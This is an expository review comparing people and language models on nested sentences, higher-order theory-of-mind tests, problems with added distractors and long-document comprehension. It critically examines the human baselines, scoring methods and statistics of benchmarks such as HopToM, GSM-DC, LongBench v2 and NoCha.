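People averaged 28.3% on the difficult sentences. On double centre-embedding, GPT-5 scored 98% and people scored 32.3%. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a group of transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, from a few years ago that handled short nested sentences almost perfectly but fell below chance on long ones, where people generally did better.

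GPT-5's 98% covers only part of what CenterBench tests. The questions about the double centre-embedded sentences are always about the innermost clause, for example "Who did the student like?" The words "the student liked" are next to each other in the sentence, so it is possible to answer without working out who called whom or who sat. CenterBench, by contrast, asks about every character. Prompts also matter. Both research groups cite a 2025 study by Hardt in which models did almost perfectly on centre-embedded sentences after seeing examples.

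Garden-path sentences were harder for the models. GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on them at low effort, but high effort raised its scores by 29 to 55 points, to over 80% on all four types. So these sentences remain difficult mainly for models that do little reasoning before answering, and for smaller models, which often did worse with thinking.

The last column of the table shows that some of the low scores have little to do with garden paths. GPT-5 got only 27% on baseline items such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which have no misleading beginning. People scored 19.1% on these, not much better than their 13.3% on the garden-path version. The question is "Did the man hunt the deer?" and the expected answer is "no". In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, an earlier study of the same kind of sentence, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) acknowledge that the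 accurate answer is "not necessarily", since the sentence doesn't say what the man hunted. A person who answers "yes" may have understood the grammar and drawn a reasonable inference.

The garden-path effect is still real. GPT-5 scored 35 points lower on the difficult version of the "complex houses" type than on the baseline, and 33 points lower on the "chef" type. In the earlier study, the researchers also asked models to split each sentence into its two events, a task with no disputed yes-or-no answer. Nearly all the models succeeded more than 90% of the time when the sentence wasn't a garden path, and all of them did worse when it was. But the effect is smaller than the raw scores suggest for the deer and policeman types, where GPT-5's scores on the two versions differed by at most eight points.

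### Half a second a word

The human scores also depend on how people had to read. Each word appeared for 400 milliseconds, followed by a 100-millisecond blank, and participants couldn't look back. They then had five seconds to answer, and a missing answer counted as wrong. The models received the whole sentence together with the question.

Some evidence suggests that this procedure isn't too harsh. In the earlier garden-path study, people read in the same way, with the same time limit. They got only 37.0% of the questions about the misleading part right, but they got 95.4% of simple questions right, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, so they could evidently read at that speed and answer in time. However, a simple question about the final event of a short sentence requires little memory, whereas nested clauses require readers to go back over several nouns, which the display prevents.

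The hurried readers' scores in the last row of the table probably understate how well people can understand these sentences. "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain" has one nested clause, so it would be level 1 in CenterBench, where volunteers scored 83%. Participants here scored 36.9% on sentences of this kind, though the questions were yes-or-no and guessing would score about 50%. The noun closest to the verb may have drawn them to the wrong answer, or they may have run out of time. At level 2, volunteers in CenterBench scored 67% and participants here 32.3%. The CenterBench figures are noisy and the questions differ, so the gap can't all be attributed to the display.

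### Models too weak or too strong to show the effect

Amouyal and colleagues also checked whether each model, like people, did worse on the difficult sentences than on the baseline items. Most did. The exceptions were the weakest models, which did badly on both, and the strongest, which did well on both.

The weakest and strongest models show little difference between the two versions because both versions fall on a flat end of the logistic curve in the previous section, near chance for the weakest models and near 100% for the strongest. Qwen3, a family of openly available models from Alibaba, shows this pattern on the sentences with two similar nouns. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), scored 52% on the difficult sentences and 51% on the baseline items. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 77% on the difficult sentences and 87% on the baseline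 items. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 91% and 87%, and GPT-5 scored 100% on both.

This "sweet spot" differs between structures. The smallest Qwen3 model already shows a gap between the two versions of double centre-embedding (52% against 77%), but only larger models show the effect on some garden-path types. The researchers counted any difference in the right direction, however small, as a match with people. With only 24 to 45 sentences per structure, some of the matches and mismatches will be due to chance. The general pattern still holds up well, except for the deer sentences, where people showed only a small effect.

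GPT-5 scored 98% on double centre-embedding and 95% on the baseline, so two nested clauses are too easy to measure how much nesting lowers its accuracy. A researcher would have to use deeper nesting or ask about the outer clauses.

Reading times let us compare people and models without relying on right answers. A model gives every word a probability, and the lower the probability, the higher the word's surprisal. People tend to slow down at words with high surprisal. Nusbaumer and colleagues used a separate set of reading times to convert surprisal into milliseconds for four small models, then predicted how much nesting should slow people down. The predicted slowdowns never exceeded 2 milliseconds, while people's were between 14 and 93. None of the models predicted that people would speed up at the second nested clause.

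Surprisal from ordinary language models also severely underestimates people's difficulty with garden-path sentences, but extra training can change this. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) describes models that were trained further on garden-path sentences. They then predicted people's slowdowns on new sentences of that kind and kept their general language ability. The ordinary models' underestimates may therefore reflect what they learned to predict more than what they could learn.

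### Beliefs about beliefs

Beliefs can nest the way clauses do. Ann may think that Ben is late, and Carl may know that Ann thinks so. In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to reason about other people's mental states, and its order is the number of nested mental states.

Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known comparison of people and models across orders, in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters. Each story came with ten true-or-false statements about what the characters think, want or feel, two for each order from 2 to 6, and ten more that tested memory for facts. They count the answerer's own mental state as the first order, so their numbers are one higher than those of researchers who count only the characters. In 2023 they collected 29,259 answers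 from adults in the UK, each of whom judged one statement, and compared them with the answers of five models, of which OpenAI's GPT-4 did best.

| Order | People | GPT-4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 100% | +4 |
| 3 | 93% | 95% | +2 |
| 4 | 82% | 73% | −9 |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | −16 |
| 6 | 82% | 93% | +11 |

Overall, people scored 90% and GPT-4 scored 89%. Street and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT-4 exceeds adult performance at order 6, but their own test found a significant difference only at order 5, where people did better. The abstract of the journal version, published in January (Street and colleagues, 2026), repeats the claim about order 6.

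The scores are also less precise than they look, because the 56 observations for each order come from only 14 different statements. The researchers presented each statement in four ways, by changing whether "true" or "false" came first in the question and by testing under two conditions. For people, the story either stayed on the screen or disappeared, and for models, the prompt was either the text people saw or a simplified one. Someone who misunderstands a statement will probably misunderstand it in all four versions, so the 56 observations are not independent.

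At order 6, GPT-4 got 4 of the 56 wrong and people got 10 wrong. A single difficult statement could account for all of GPT-4's errors, and two or three could account for all of people's. If the four versions of a statement always produced the same answer, the standard error of a score of 82% would be about 10 points instead of 5. This possible dependence between versions also weakens the evidence that people do better at order 5, where they made one error and GPT-4 made ten.

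The researchers also scored people by majority vote, because they had about 52 human answers for each version of each statement and only one from the model. As in the English Winograd study, a majority can be right more often than its members, and the difference can be much larger with 50 voters than with three. Suppose each of 51 people has a 60% chance of judging a statement correctly, independently of the others. Their majority will be right about 93% of the time. People's score of 98% at order 5 could come from individuals who are right about two times in three.

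Majority voting can also lower the score when most people misread a statement, since the minority's correct answers are ignored. But if more than half of people judge most statements correctly, as the high scores suggest, voting produces a higher score than a typical individual would get. The phrase "adult human performance" in the paper's title therefore describes a panel of about 50 adults, and GPT-4 may well have beaten the average adult by more than the table shows. Calculating the average accuracy at each order from the individual answers would be simple and could settle the matter.

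Some researchers dispute what these results show. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) distinguishes between matching people's answers and matching the mental computations behind them. It compares the problem to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead shows self-recognition if it sees its reflection and touches the dot. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass without recognising itself. Street and colleagues were cautious about this from the start. The 2024 version of their paper asked whether models had developed higher-order theory of mind, and the journal version asks whether they can "perform tasks which require" it.

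### Shortcuts past the deeper levels

It is also unclear whether the questions at higher orders are harder. In the table, people's accuracy falls at order 4 and rises again at order 5. Street and colleagues speculate that a new mental process may take over at order 5, but the statements at that order may just be easier.

Psychologists had already found reasons to doubt such tests. Many believed that people can follow about five steps of "he thinks that she thinks", although they manage only one or two in other kinds of recursive thinking. But in *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Valle, Massaro and colleagues, 2015), 110 adolescents and young adults did worse at the third, fourth and fifth levels than at the first two, and those with better working memory did better overall. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues argued in *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception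 to limitations on recursive thinking?* (2023) that people could answer many of the questions by following only part of the chain.

Wilson and colleagues rewrote the questions to block this shortcut. At level 5, 76 participants scored 80% on the original questions and 17% on the new ones. In a second experiment, people scored 15%, but 45% when they had large bonuses for accuracy, encouragement to take their time and help with a strategy. Effort and assistance can therefore triple a human baseline for deeply nested beliefs, a larger change than most gaps between people and models in this area.

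*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in tests for models. Suppose a question asks where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched together as someone moved the cake for the last time, all four beliefs are the same, and a reader can answer by remembering where the cake went. The paper therefore defines a question's effective order as the number of different events a reader needs to work out all the steps of the chain (what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on). The effective order is one in this example, but it could be four if Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan had each seen or missed different moves.

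They examined the statements that Street and colleagues had used and found that the average effective order at published levels 2 to 6 was 1.00, 1.07, 1.50, 1.50 and 2.00. No statement had an effective order above three. For 10 of 21 true statements with at least three nested mental states, the story stated the nested mental state explicitly. They used a language model for this annotation, so single judgements may be wrong, but the levels are clearly much closer together than their numbers suggest. They found a similar problem in Hi-ToM, a test from 2023, where only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions had an effective order of four.

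You and colleagues then wrote their own test, HopToM, whose questions have an effective order as high as the wording suggests. They gave it to four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and to 20 people. Here the order counts only the characters' beliefs. The scores below are for models without thinking mode.

| Order | People | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
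| 1 | 58.3% | 92.0% | 69.5% |
| 2 | 31.7% | 62.0% | 33.0% |
| 3 | 58.3% | 58.5% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 32.5% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 11.7% | 36.0% | 21.5% |

The four models averaged 73.5% at order 1 and 20.0% at order 4. GPT-6 Sol leads people by about 30 points at orders 1 and 2, is level with them at order 3 and leads by about 25 points at orders 4 and 5. Claude Opus 5.5 is behind people only at order 3, where people's scores jump back up. People read only three stories, with one question of this kind per story at each order, so a single easy question could explain much of that jump. At order 4, people got only 4 of 60 answers right, which left their scores little room to fall further. People also couldn't reread the stories, whereas the models could.

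HopToM has comparison questions that are worded the same way but can be answered with a shortcut. On fourth-order questions, people got 41.7% of those with a shortcut right, compared with 6.7% of those without one. Models use shortcuts too. When Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, got a fourth-order question wrong, its answer was correct for a shorter version of the chain 75% of the time. For a Qwen3 model, the figure was 50%.

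The models' scores depend heavily on the test conditions. With thinking mode on, the four models averaged 60.5% at order 4 and 57.9% at order 5, about three times their scores without it. People's typed answers at order 4 scored 13 points lower than the models without thinking and 54 points lower than the models with it. The answer format also matters, but much more for some models than others. When You and colleagues gave seven options instead of asking for an open answer, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 35.2% to 89.2% on the questions without shared-event shortcuts, while GPT-6 Sol went from 55.4% to 55.6%, so which model scored higher depended on whether the test was multiple choice.

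Harder questions also bring back the problem of auxiliary demands. Hu and colleagues warn that test items designed to trip models up may measure general reasoning more than theory of mind. HopToM is open to this objection. A short program by You and colleagues looks up who saw what and when. Given correct records of the events, it answered all 90 questions in one set, including those at order 5, without any concept of belief. Much of the difficulty may therefore lie in keeping track of events in a story, which the 20 people had to do from memory.

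## Added distractors

A distractor is extra material that leaves the question and its answer unchanged. The reader has to do extra work to ignore it, whereas a more deeply nested sentence or a longer chain of beliefs changes what the reader has to work out. Ignoring distractors is an auxiliary demand in an arithmetic test, but it is a large part of the skill in tasks such as finding one clause in a long contract.

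*BanglaMATH* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) gives an example about toy cars. Sentu has more cars than Mintu. If Sentu gave Mintu two cars, they would have the same number, but instead he takes two of Mintu's and then has twice as many as Mintu. How many did each start with? Sentu must have started with four more cars than Mintu, since giving away two would make them equal. If Mintu started with M cars, Sentu ends up with M + 6 and Mintu with M − 2, so M + 6 = 2(M − 2). Mintu therefore started with 10 cars and Sentu with 14.

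Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, solved this version. Prama and colleagues then added that there were fewer than 25 cars in total, which is true and unnecessary but looks like a condition of the problem. The model's answer changed to 6 and 10, with the explanation that only this pair met both conditions. But with those numbers Sentu would end up with 12 cars, three times as many as Mintu's 4. When the researchers also added the price of a car and the hours Sentu and Mintu played each day, the model's explanations described both as irrelevant, but its answer stayed wrong.

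Adding more such sentences raises the level, and so does making the distractors more like the problem. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) surround a problem about Julia's scones with other problems, about Gavin's catches in the easier version and Julia's cookies in the more confusing one. Position may matter too, so they keep the target problem in the same relative place as they add distractors. They also give the model a second task, such as remembering three words, counting how often "the" appears, or multiplying 34 by 26. This is a different burden because the test-taker has to do the second task rather than ignore it.

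### What distraction does to people

In the flanker task, which Eriksen and Eriksen introduced in 1974, people respond to the letter in the middle of a string and ignore its neighbours. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) uses a version in which people press one key for X or C and another for B or V. The neighbours are congruent if they are assigned to the same key as the middle letter, and incongruent if they are assigned to the other key. People answer as fast as they can, typically in 300 to 500 milliseconds, and incongruent neighbours make them slower and less accurate.

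The classic result is that conflicting neighbours slow people down, but they also increase errors. In the data from 519 people that *CogBattery* uses, conflicting neighbours raised the error rate by 5.9 percentage points. For 54 open models, which saw rows of arrows as text, the average increase was 12.5 points. The difference between people and models could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 14 points.

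However, that average is affected by a floor effect, because only 18 of the models did reliably better than chance when all the arrows pointed the same way. Among those 18, errors increased by 32 points more than people's did. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* reports a similar result with 32 letter strings. Models were nearly perfect on the congruent strings but scored about 40% to 60% on the incongruent ones, where guessing between two keys would score 50%.

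No people took the text versions in *CogBattery*. The human errors come from people who had to answer quickly, whereas the models had no deadline. With unlimited time, people would presumably make almost no errors on a row of arrows, so a fairer comparison would probably favour them more. In the Stroop task, where the test-taker names a colour and ignores a conflicting word, conflict lowered people's accuracy from 97.6% to 92.5% and the models' from 92.6% to 55.5%. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, though, conflict raised the error rate by only about 4 points more than it did for people, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

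Distraction also affects learning. When Harp and Mayer (1998) added interesting but irrelevant details to instructional passages, readers recalled fewer of the main ideas and did worse on problems that required applying what they had read, according to Gupta and colleagues. A distractor's similarity to the task material matters for people too. In a 2009 experiment by Marsh, Hughes and Jones, irrelevant speech disrupted people's recall of words by category more when the speech was related in meaning to the words.

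These experiments show that distractors hurt people's performance, but none gives an accuracy curve to compare with a model's. Harp and Mayer tested what readers had learned from a passage, while a model solving a word problem still has the text in its input.

### The same items for people and models

Analogy puzzles provide the closest comparisons. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (*LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, 2024) showed people and models rows that pair words with symbols. If "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, then "oval" should go with c c. The distractor was an unrelated row, such as "pillow" paired with A P.

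The participants were 132 students at Brown University. Each answered four questions of one type and saw the right answer after each, and the models received the earlier questions and answers in their prompts. The irrelevant row lowered scores by about 25 points both for people and for the three strongest of the seven models tested, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 405B. But only 18 people took each of the two versions, giving 72 answers per version, so the standard error of the human drop is about seven points even if each person's four answers are independent. The models all date from 2024 or earlier.

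Other changes lowered the models' scores much more than people's. When the words were unrelated to one another ("banana", "fireplace", "bean", "plug"), the answer still followed from the symbols alone, but people scored about 15 points lower than on the ordinary puzzles. Claude 3 scored about 50 points lower and GPT-4 between 40 and 60, although both got 80% to 90% right when they saw only the symbols. Shuffling the rows lowered the scores of all three models and left people's about the same. Only 14 people saw the unrelated words, but the difference between people and models is large enough that the small sample probably doesn't matter much.

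Misleading words lowered people's scores too. When only the last word was out of place, as in "square", "rectangle", "circle", "lime", both people and Claude 3 scored about 50 points lower than with symbols alone. Musker and colleagues point out that a different answer may be reasonable in this case. They also tested an online sample, which scored 10 to 20 points lower than the students in all but one condition, so whether a model matched human performance depended partly on which group it was compared with.

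*ParallelPARC* (Sultan, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) tests whether readers can find analogies between paragraphs about scientific processes. For example, the reader sees a paragraph about how bats emit sound and interpret the echo, then has to pick the most analogous of four others. The right answer might be about submarines using sonar. In the easy version, the three wrong options are random. In the hard version, one of them describes a submarine that interprets the echo before it emits the sound, so the details match but the order of events doesn't. These distractors are wrong answers, not extra text to filter out, so they test how well the reader judges similarity.

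Sultan and colleagues conclude that the added distractors confuse models but not people. Three workers judged each item, and their majority vote was correct on 100% of 25 easy items and 96% of 50 hard ones. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 83.2% on 310 items. However, the share of items on which all three workers agreed fell from 88% for the easy items to 66% for the hard ones, and whenever they disagreed, at least one of them was wrong. We can calculate from these figures how well the workers did individually.

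| | Random wrong options | With lures |
|---|---|---|
| People, majority of three | 100% | 96% |
| People, individually | 96% | 85–87% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 83.2% |

The average worker lost about 10 points and GPT-4 lost 12. The distractors did confuse people, but the majority vote hid most of the effect. There were too few human items to tell which drop was larger.

A second task in the same study asked whether two paragraphs were analogous. GPT-4 rejected only 34.8% of the lures, while the workers' majority rejected all of them. But the workers also rejected 42% of the real analogies, so part of the difference on lures came from their being stricter. Overall, the workers scored 79% and GPT-4 scored 79.5%. After seeing examples of their mistakes, the workers reached 92.5% on a new set of 40 items, while GPT-4 with examples of its own mistakes stayed at 78%. This difference in learning from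 feedback may be more informative than the difference on lures.

The widest gap between people and models is in *ARN* (2023), where the task is to tell analogous stories from distractors. People scored 96% overall and between 91.4% and 98.6% on each of its four parts. Models scored 57%, and 33.9% when the right story was on a different subject and the wrong one looked similar on the surface. That is below the 50% expected from guessing between two stories, so the resemblance was misleading them. These results are for 2023 models, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

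### Accuracy curves for models alone

Matched human scores are much harder to find for arithmetic, logic puzzles and questions about documents. The main studies of distractors in these areas test only models, so they can't establish that distractors hurt models more than people. Prama and colleagues write that people consider the school problems in their study relatively simple for an average adult, but they didn't test any adults. When they added one to four distractors to 60 of the problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 both lost about 20% at two distractors.

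This line of work goes back to 2023, when Shi and colleagues found that adding a single irrelevant sentence to school maths problems lowered models' accuracy. Another early test, *CMATH* (2023), added up to five distractors, each containing one number, to Chinese school problems.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built a benchmark called GSM-DC to control distractors more finely. Each problem starts as a dependency graph, a diagram in which each quantity is a point and arrows lead to the quantities that depend on it. A program finds the path of calculations that leads to the answer, adds quantities that are not on the path, and turns the whole graph into sentences. In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets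 as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The path to the answer goes from 3 to 4 to 16. The number of T&T supermarkets on the Engineering Campus is a distractor, and so is the number of seafood supermarkets, which depends on the answer but isn't needed to find it.

Yang and colleagues gave six models problems with two to five steps and one to 15 distractors, with 100 problems for each combination. The main score counts a solution as correct only if every written equation is right. At five steps, Grok-3 Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. They call GPT-4.1's decline steeper, but both models lost 24 percentage points. In log odds, GPT-4.1 lost more than twice as much (2.8 against 1.2), but the 2.8 is unreliable because a score of 2% is so close to zero.

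They also describe the error rate as growing with the number of distractors raised to a power. For Grok-3 Beta, that power increases from 0.11 at two steps to 0.49 at five. A power of 0.49 would almost quadruple the error rate between one distractor and 15, but Grok's rose only from 57% to 81%, so the formula fits these scores poorly.

Final-answer accuracy stayed relatively high, which suggests that distractors harmed the written steps more than the results. A human baseline would therefore need people to write out every equation. They would also have to learn GSM-DC's unusual arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5, so the expected answer to the supermarket problem is 1, not 16.

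In *CogniLoad*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025) vary distraction separately from difficulty and length. Their puzzles describe people with attributes such as sock colour and the music they last heard. A list of 20 to 250 statements then changes these attributes, for example by having everyone in green socks listen to electronic music, and each puzzle ends with a question about one person. They set the number of statements, the share that affect this person, and the difficulty, which controls the number of people, attributes and conditions.

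Across 22 models, length had the largest effect. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 100% at the lowest difficulty to 82% at the highest, but 12 of the models were already below 50% by the middle level. Accuracy tended to be lowest when relevant and irrelevant statements were mixed, and higher towards either extreme. The design may explain this U shape. Because the length is fixed, every added distractor replaces a relevant statement, which makes the puzzle harder by adding distraction but easier by removing a step. In a list of 100 statements, a puzzle with 5% distractors changes the person 95 times, and one with 95% distractors changes them only five times.

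Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added distractors to 11 existing datasets covering document search, reasoning, alignment and the use of tools. They compared the clean prompts with versions that added a random document, a random chat history, or a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8% on the clean prompts, 70.8% with a random document, 62.5% with a random chat and 48.0% with the similar passage. With the similar passage, its score fell only from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition maths, but from 84.0% to 33.0% on one set of questions about documents. Misleading passages presumably do the most harm when the answer has to come from a passage.

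The headline drop of "up to 80%" depends on how the scores are averaged. It comes from an 8-billion-parameter model whose harmonic mean fell from 32.4% to 6.3%. The lowest scores dominate this kind of average, and one of the 11 scores was 0.8%. The model's ordinary average fell from 48.5% to 26.8%, a relative drop of 45%.

Lee and colleagues also report that, with distractors present, accuracy was lower when models wrote longer reasoning. On nested clauses, however, thinking mode usually helped. The two findings may not conflict, because models may write more on the questions that are hardest for them, and that difficulty would then explain the lower accuracy.

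Gupta and colleagues ran the most systematic study of how problems are presented. They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on three kinds of problem, 200 of each: maths word problems, chains in which one substance turns into another, and analogies with a hidden rule. Each distractor was a whole extra problem.

| Distractors | Maths | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.3% | 93.3% | 75.5% |
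| 9 | 87.8% | 93.8% | 41.9% |
| 19 | 86.8% | 90.8% | 38.3% |
| 49 | 75.3% | 78.6% | not tested |

Average maths scores hardly changed until there were many distractors, but the effect varied widely between models. With 49 distractors, Qwen3-14B lost 1.5 points on maths and Llama 3.1 8B lost 30.5. Adding a second task lowered scores by at most about 6 points. Scrambling the order of the statements across problems added no words but lowered maths scores far more, from 89.5% to 55.1%. In a more realistic test on legal contracts, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average score fell from 74.4 to 47.5 out of 100 when the models had to find a clause among many unrelated passages, although this also made the text much longer.

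Gupta and colleagues expect people to slow down and make more errors as the number of distractors grows, and to make more errors when the distractors are similar to the problem. They leave the matched human study for later. For the models, similar distractors lowered maths scores from 87.8% to 79.7% but raised scores on the chains from 93.8% to 97.8%, so their prediction about people may not hold for every task either.

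The missing human scores matter for interpreting the analogy results. Similar distractors cut accuracy on the analogies from 52.3% to 21.0%, the largest effect of similarity in the study. In these puzzles, a model might see some pairs of states and cities that follow one rule and others that follow a different rule, and then have to complete a new pair. The prompt doesn't seem to indicate which rule applies. If people also scored about 20%, the puzzles would be ambiguous and the drop would have little to do with distraction.

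## Longer texts

Most of the distractors in the previous section also made the text longer, but a text can be long without distractors. Length affects people and models differently. People read one word after another, so a long text takes them longer to read. They also forget what they read fifty pages earlier and have to search for it again. A language model takes in the whole text at once, up to a maximum called its context window. Developers measure this in tokens, which are pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. A model reads very quickly, but it can fail to find the relevant passages or to combine them when they are far apart.

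Researchers vary length in two main ways. They can pad a short problem with irrelevant text, which keeps the question and the evidence the same at every length, or they can choose longer documents, which is more realistic but also changes the questions. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) points out that LongBench v2, which is built from real documents, doesn't control length and difficulty separately. Fiction.liveBench, described by Epoch AI, is a compromise between the two methods. It has 36 questions about 30 stories, and each story comes in several shortened versions that keep the key details.

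### Fifteen minutes for a 54,000-word text

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) compared people and models on 503 four-option questions about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. A group of 97 students and graduates wrote questions about documents they had read, such as research papers, novels, financial reports and computer code. Then 24 of them acted as reviewers and answered questions that others had written. Reviewers could use a search function, and after 15 minutes they could answer "I don't know".

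The reviewers got 53.7% right, and the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024, got 57.7%. The median text has 54,000 words, which take 3.75 hours to read at 240 words a minute. At that speed, a person reads 3,600 words in 15 minutes, less than half of even the shortest text. Most reviewers did not use the full 15 minutes, and their median time for each of the six kinds of task was between six and nine minutes. They earned a flat 25 yuan per question. So the human baseline measures how well an educated person can find an answer in an unfamiliar document in a few minutes, not how well people understand long texts.

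Reviewers gave up on 8% of the questions, and these count as wrong. If they had guessed instead, they would have scored about 55.7%, which would halve the model's lead.

| Length of text | Questions | People | o1-preview | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 32,000 words | 180 | 47.2% | 62.6% | +15.4 |
| 32,000 to 128,000 words | 215 | 59.1% | 53.5% | −5.6 |
| Over 128,000 words | 108 | 53.7% | 58.1% | +4.4 |

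On these figures, the lead changes hands twice, but only the first gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. The model's lead there is 15.4 points with a standard error of about 5, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The other two gaps have standard errors of about 5 and 7 points, so either could easily be zero. These estimates treat the answers of people and the model as independent. Both answered the same questions, so the true errors may be a little smaller. Between the first two bands, the gap changed by 21 points, three times the standard error of that change. The model's lead therefore did shrink, but the data do not establish that people overtook it.

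On the longest texts, o1-preview did at least as well as people even though it was never given a complete text. Its context window was 128,000 tokens, or roughly 100,000 words, and Bai and colleagues cut the middle out of any text that didn't fit.

### What else changes with length

People did better on medium texts than on short ones, which may be because the length bands also contain different kinds of task. The gap between people and models on each kind of task also varies between bands. The table shows this for GPT-4o, the best model when answering directly.

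| Kind of task | Questions | Median words | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 175 | 51,000 | 55% | 49% |
| Several documents | 125 | 34,000 | 36% | 44% |
| Learning from a long text | 81 | 71,000 | 63% | 58% |
| Past conversations | 39 | 25,000 | 79% | 46% |
| Computer code | 50 | 167,000 | 44% | 56% |
| Tables and other structured data | 33 | 49,000 | 73% | 52% |

People outscore the model by 33 points on conversations but trail it by 12 on code, so a length band with more code and fewer conversations would favour the model even if length had no effect on scores. People did worst on questions about sets of academic papers, scoring 22%. At least half of those 50 questions fall in the shortest band, which helps to explain people's low score in that band.

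For this reason, Bai and colleagues warn against comparing a single model's scores across bands, and recommend comparing test-takers within each band. This is good advice, but they also suggest that if one model leads on short texts and another on long ones, the second is better at handling length. That doesn't follow, because the second model might just be better at the kinds of task that come with long texts.

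The selection of questions also affected the scores. Bai and colleagues rejected a question if three smaller models all answered it correctly, which lowers models' scores, or if the reviewer answered it correctly within three minutes, which lowers people's scores. Reviewers rejected about 7% of submissions as too easy. If those questions had stayed in the test, people would have scored roughly 57%, although the models would probably have scored higher too. Finding an answer in three minutes is presumably easier in a short text, so the three-minute rule may have lowered people's scores most in the shortest band. The three smaller models could each take in only 128,000 tokens, so they may have failed more often on long texts, and fewer questions about those texts may have been rejected. These two effects change the gap between people and models in opposite directions, and it is hard to know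 which is larger.

An even larger crossover appears when Bai and colleagues divide the questions by difficulty. People scored 100% on the easy questions and 25.1% on the hard ones, while o1-preview scored 66.8% and 52.1%. But a question counted as hard only if at least two of the three smaller models failed it and the reviewer couldn't solve it within ten minutes. Because the reviewers' own results helped decide which questions were hard, their scores on the two groups are almost no evidence of how people respond to difficulty.

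Newer models have pulled further ahead. On the LongBench v2 leaderboard, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, dated March 2025, scored 63.3% overall, with 67.2% on short texts, 56.3% on medium ones and 71.0% on long ones. It led people by 20 points on the short texts and 17 on the long ones, and trailed them by 3 on the medium ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models in *ATLAS* and reported higher scores for more recent ones: 73.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 72.5% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. However, each of these scores averages LongBench v2 with a separate set of 100 questions, so we can't compare them directly with people's 53.7%.

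Some scores come from a reduced set of questions. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports results for all 503 questions and for a subset of 416. The subset leaves out 40% of the questions about code, where people did badly, and a third of those about structured data, where they did well. Comparing models with people on the subset would require a new human baseline.

### Readers who had finished the book

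People do much better when they have had time to read. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) built NoCha, a test made of 1,001 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about 67 novels, almost all published in 2023 or 2024. In an example on the NoCha website, about *The Tainted Cup*, the true claim is that a character can't work out what type of portal a key opens despite her skills, and the false one is that her skills let her do so. The novels average 98,500 words, or almost seven hours of reading.

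Eighteen freelancers and five volunteers, three of them members of the research team, wrote the claims about books they had read. For the human baseline, Karpinska and colleagues hired a new reader for each of six novels who had already read the book. These readers judged 152 claims, and their answers matched the labels on 148 (97.4%). The best model, GPT-4o, received each novel in its prompt and scored 55.8%.

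These two percentages measure different things. The human figure counts single claims, but a model gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. If the 152 claims formed 76 complete pairs, the readers got between 72 and 74 pairs right, or 95% to 97%. In the other direction, GPT-4o's 55.8% of pairs means that it got somewhere between 56% and 78% of claims right. People therefore led by at least 19 points on either measure. Six readers is a small group, but it's unlikely that a larger one would have closed a gap of that size. (GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.)

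LongBench v2 has 30 questions about literature, mostly novels, with a median length of 72,000 words. People typically spent eight and a half minutes on each question and scored 47%. The difference between this and the 97% people scored on NoCha is probably mostly due to time, although the tests ask different kinds of question and guessing earns 50% on a single NoCha claim but only 25% in LongBench v2. A model that beats the people tested on LongBench v2 could easily lose to those tested on NoCha.

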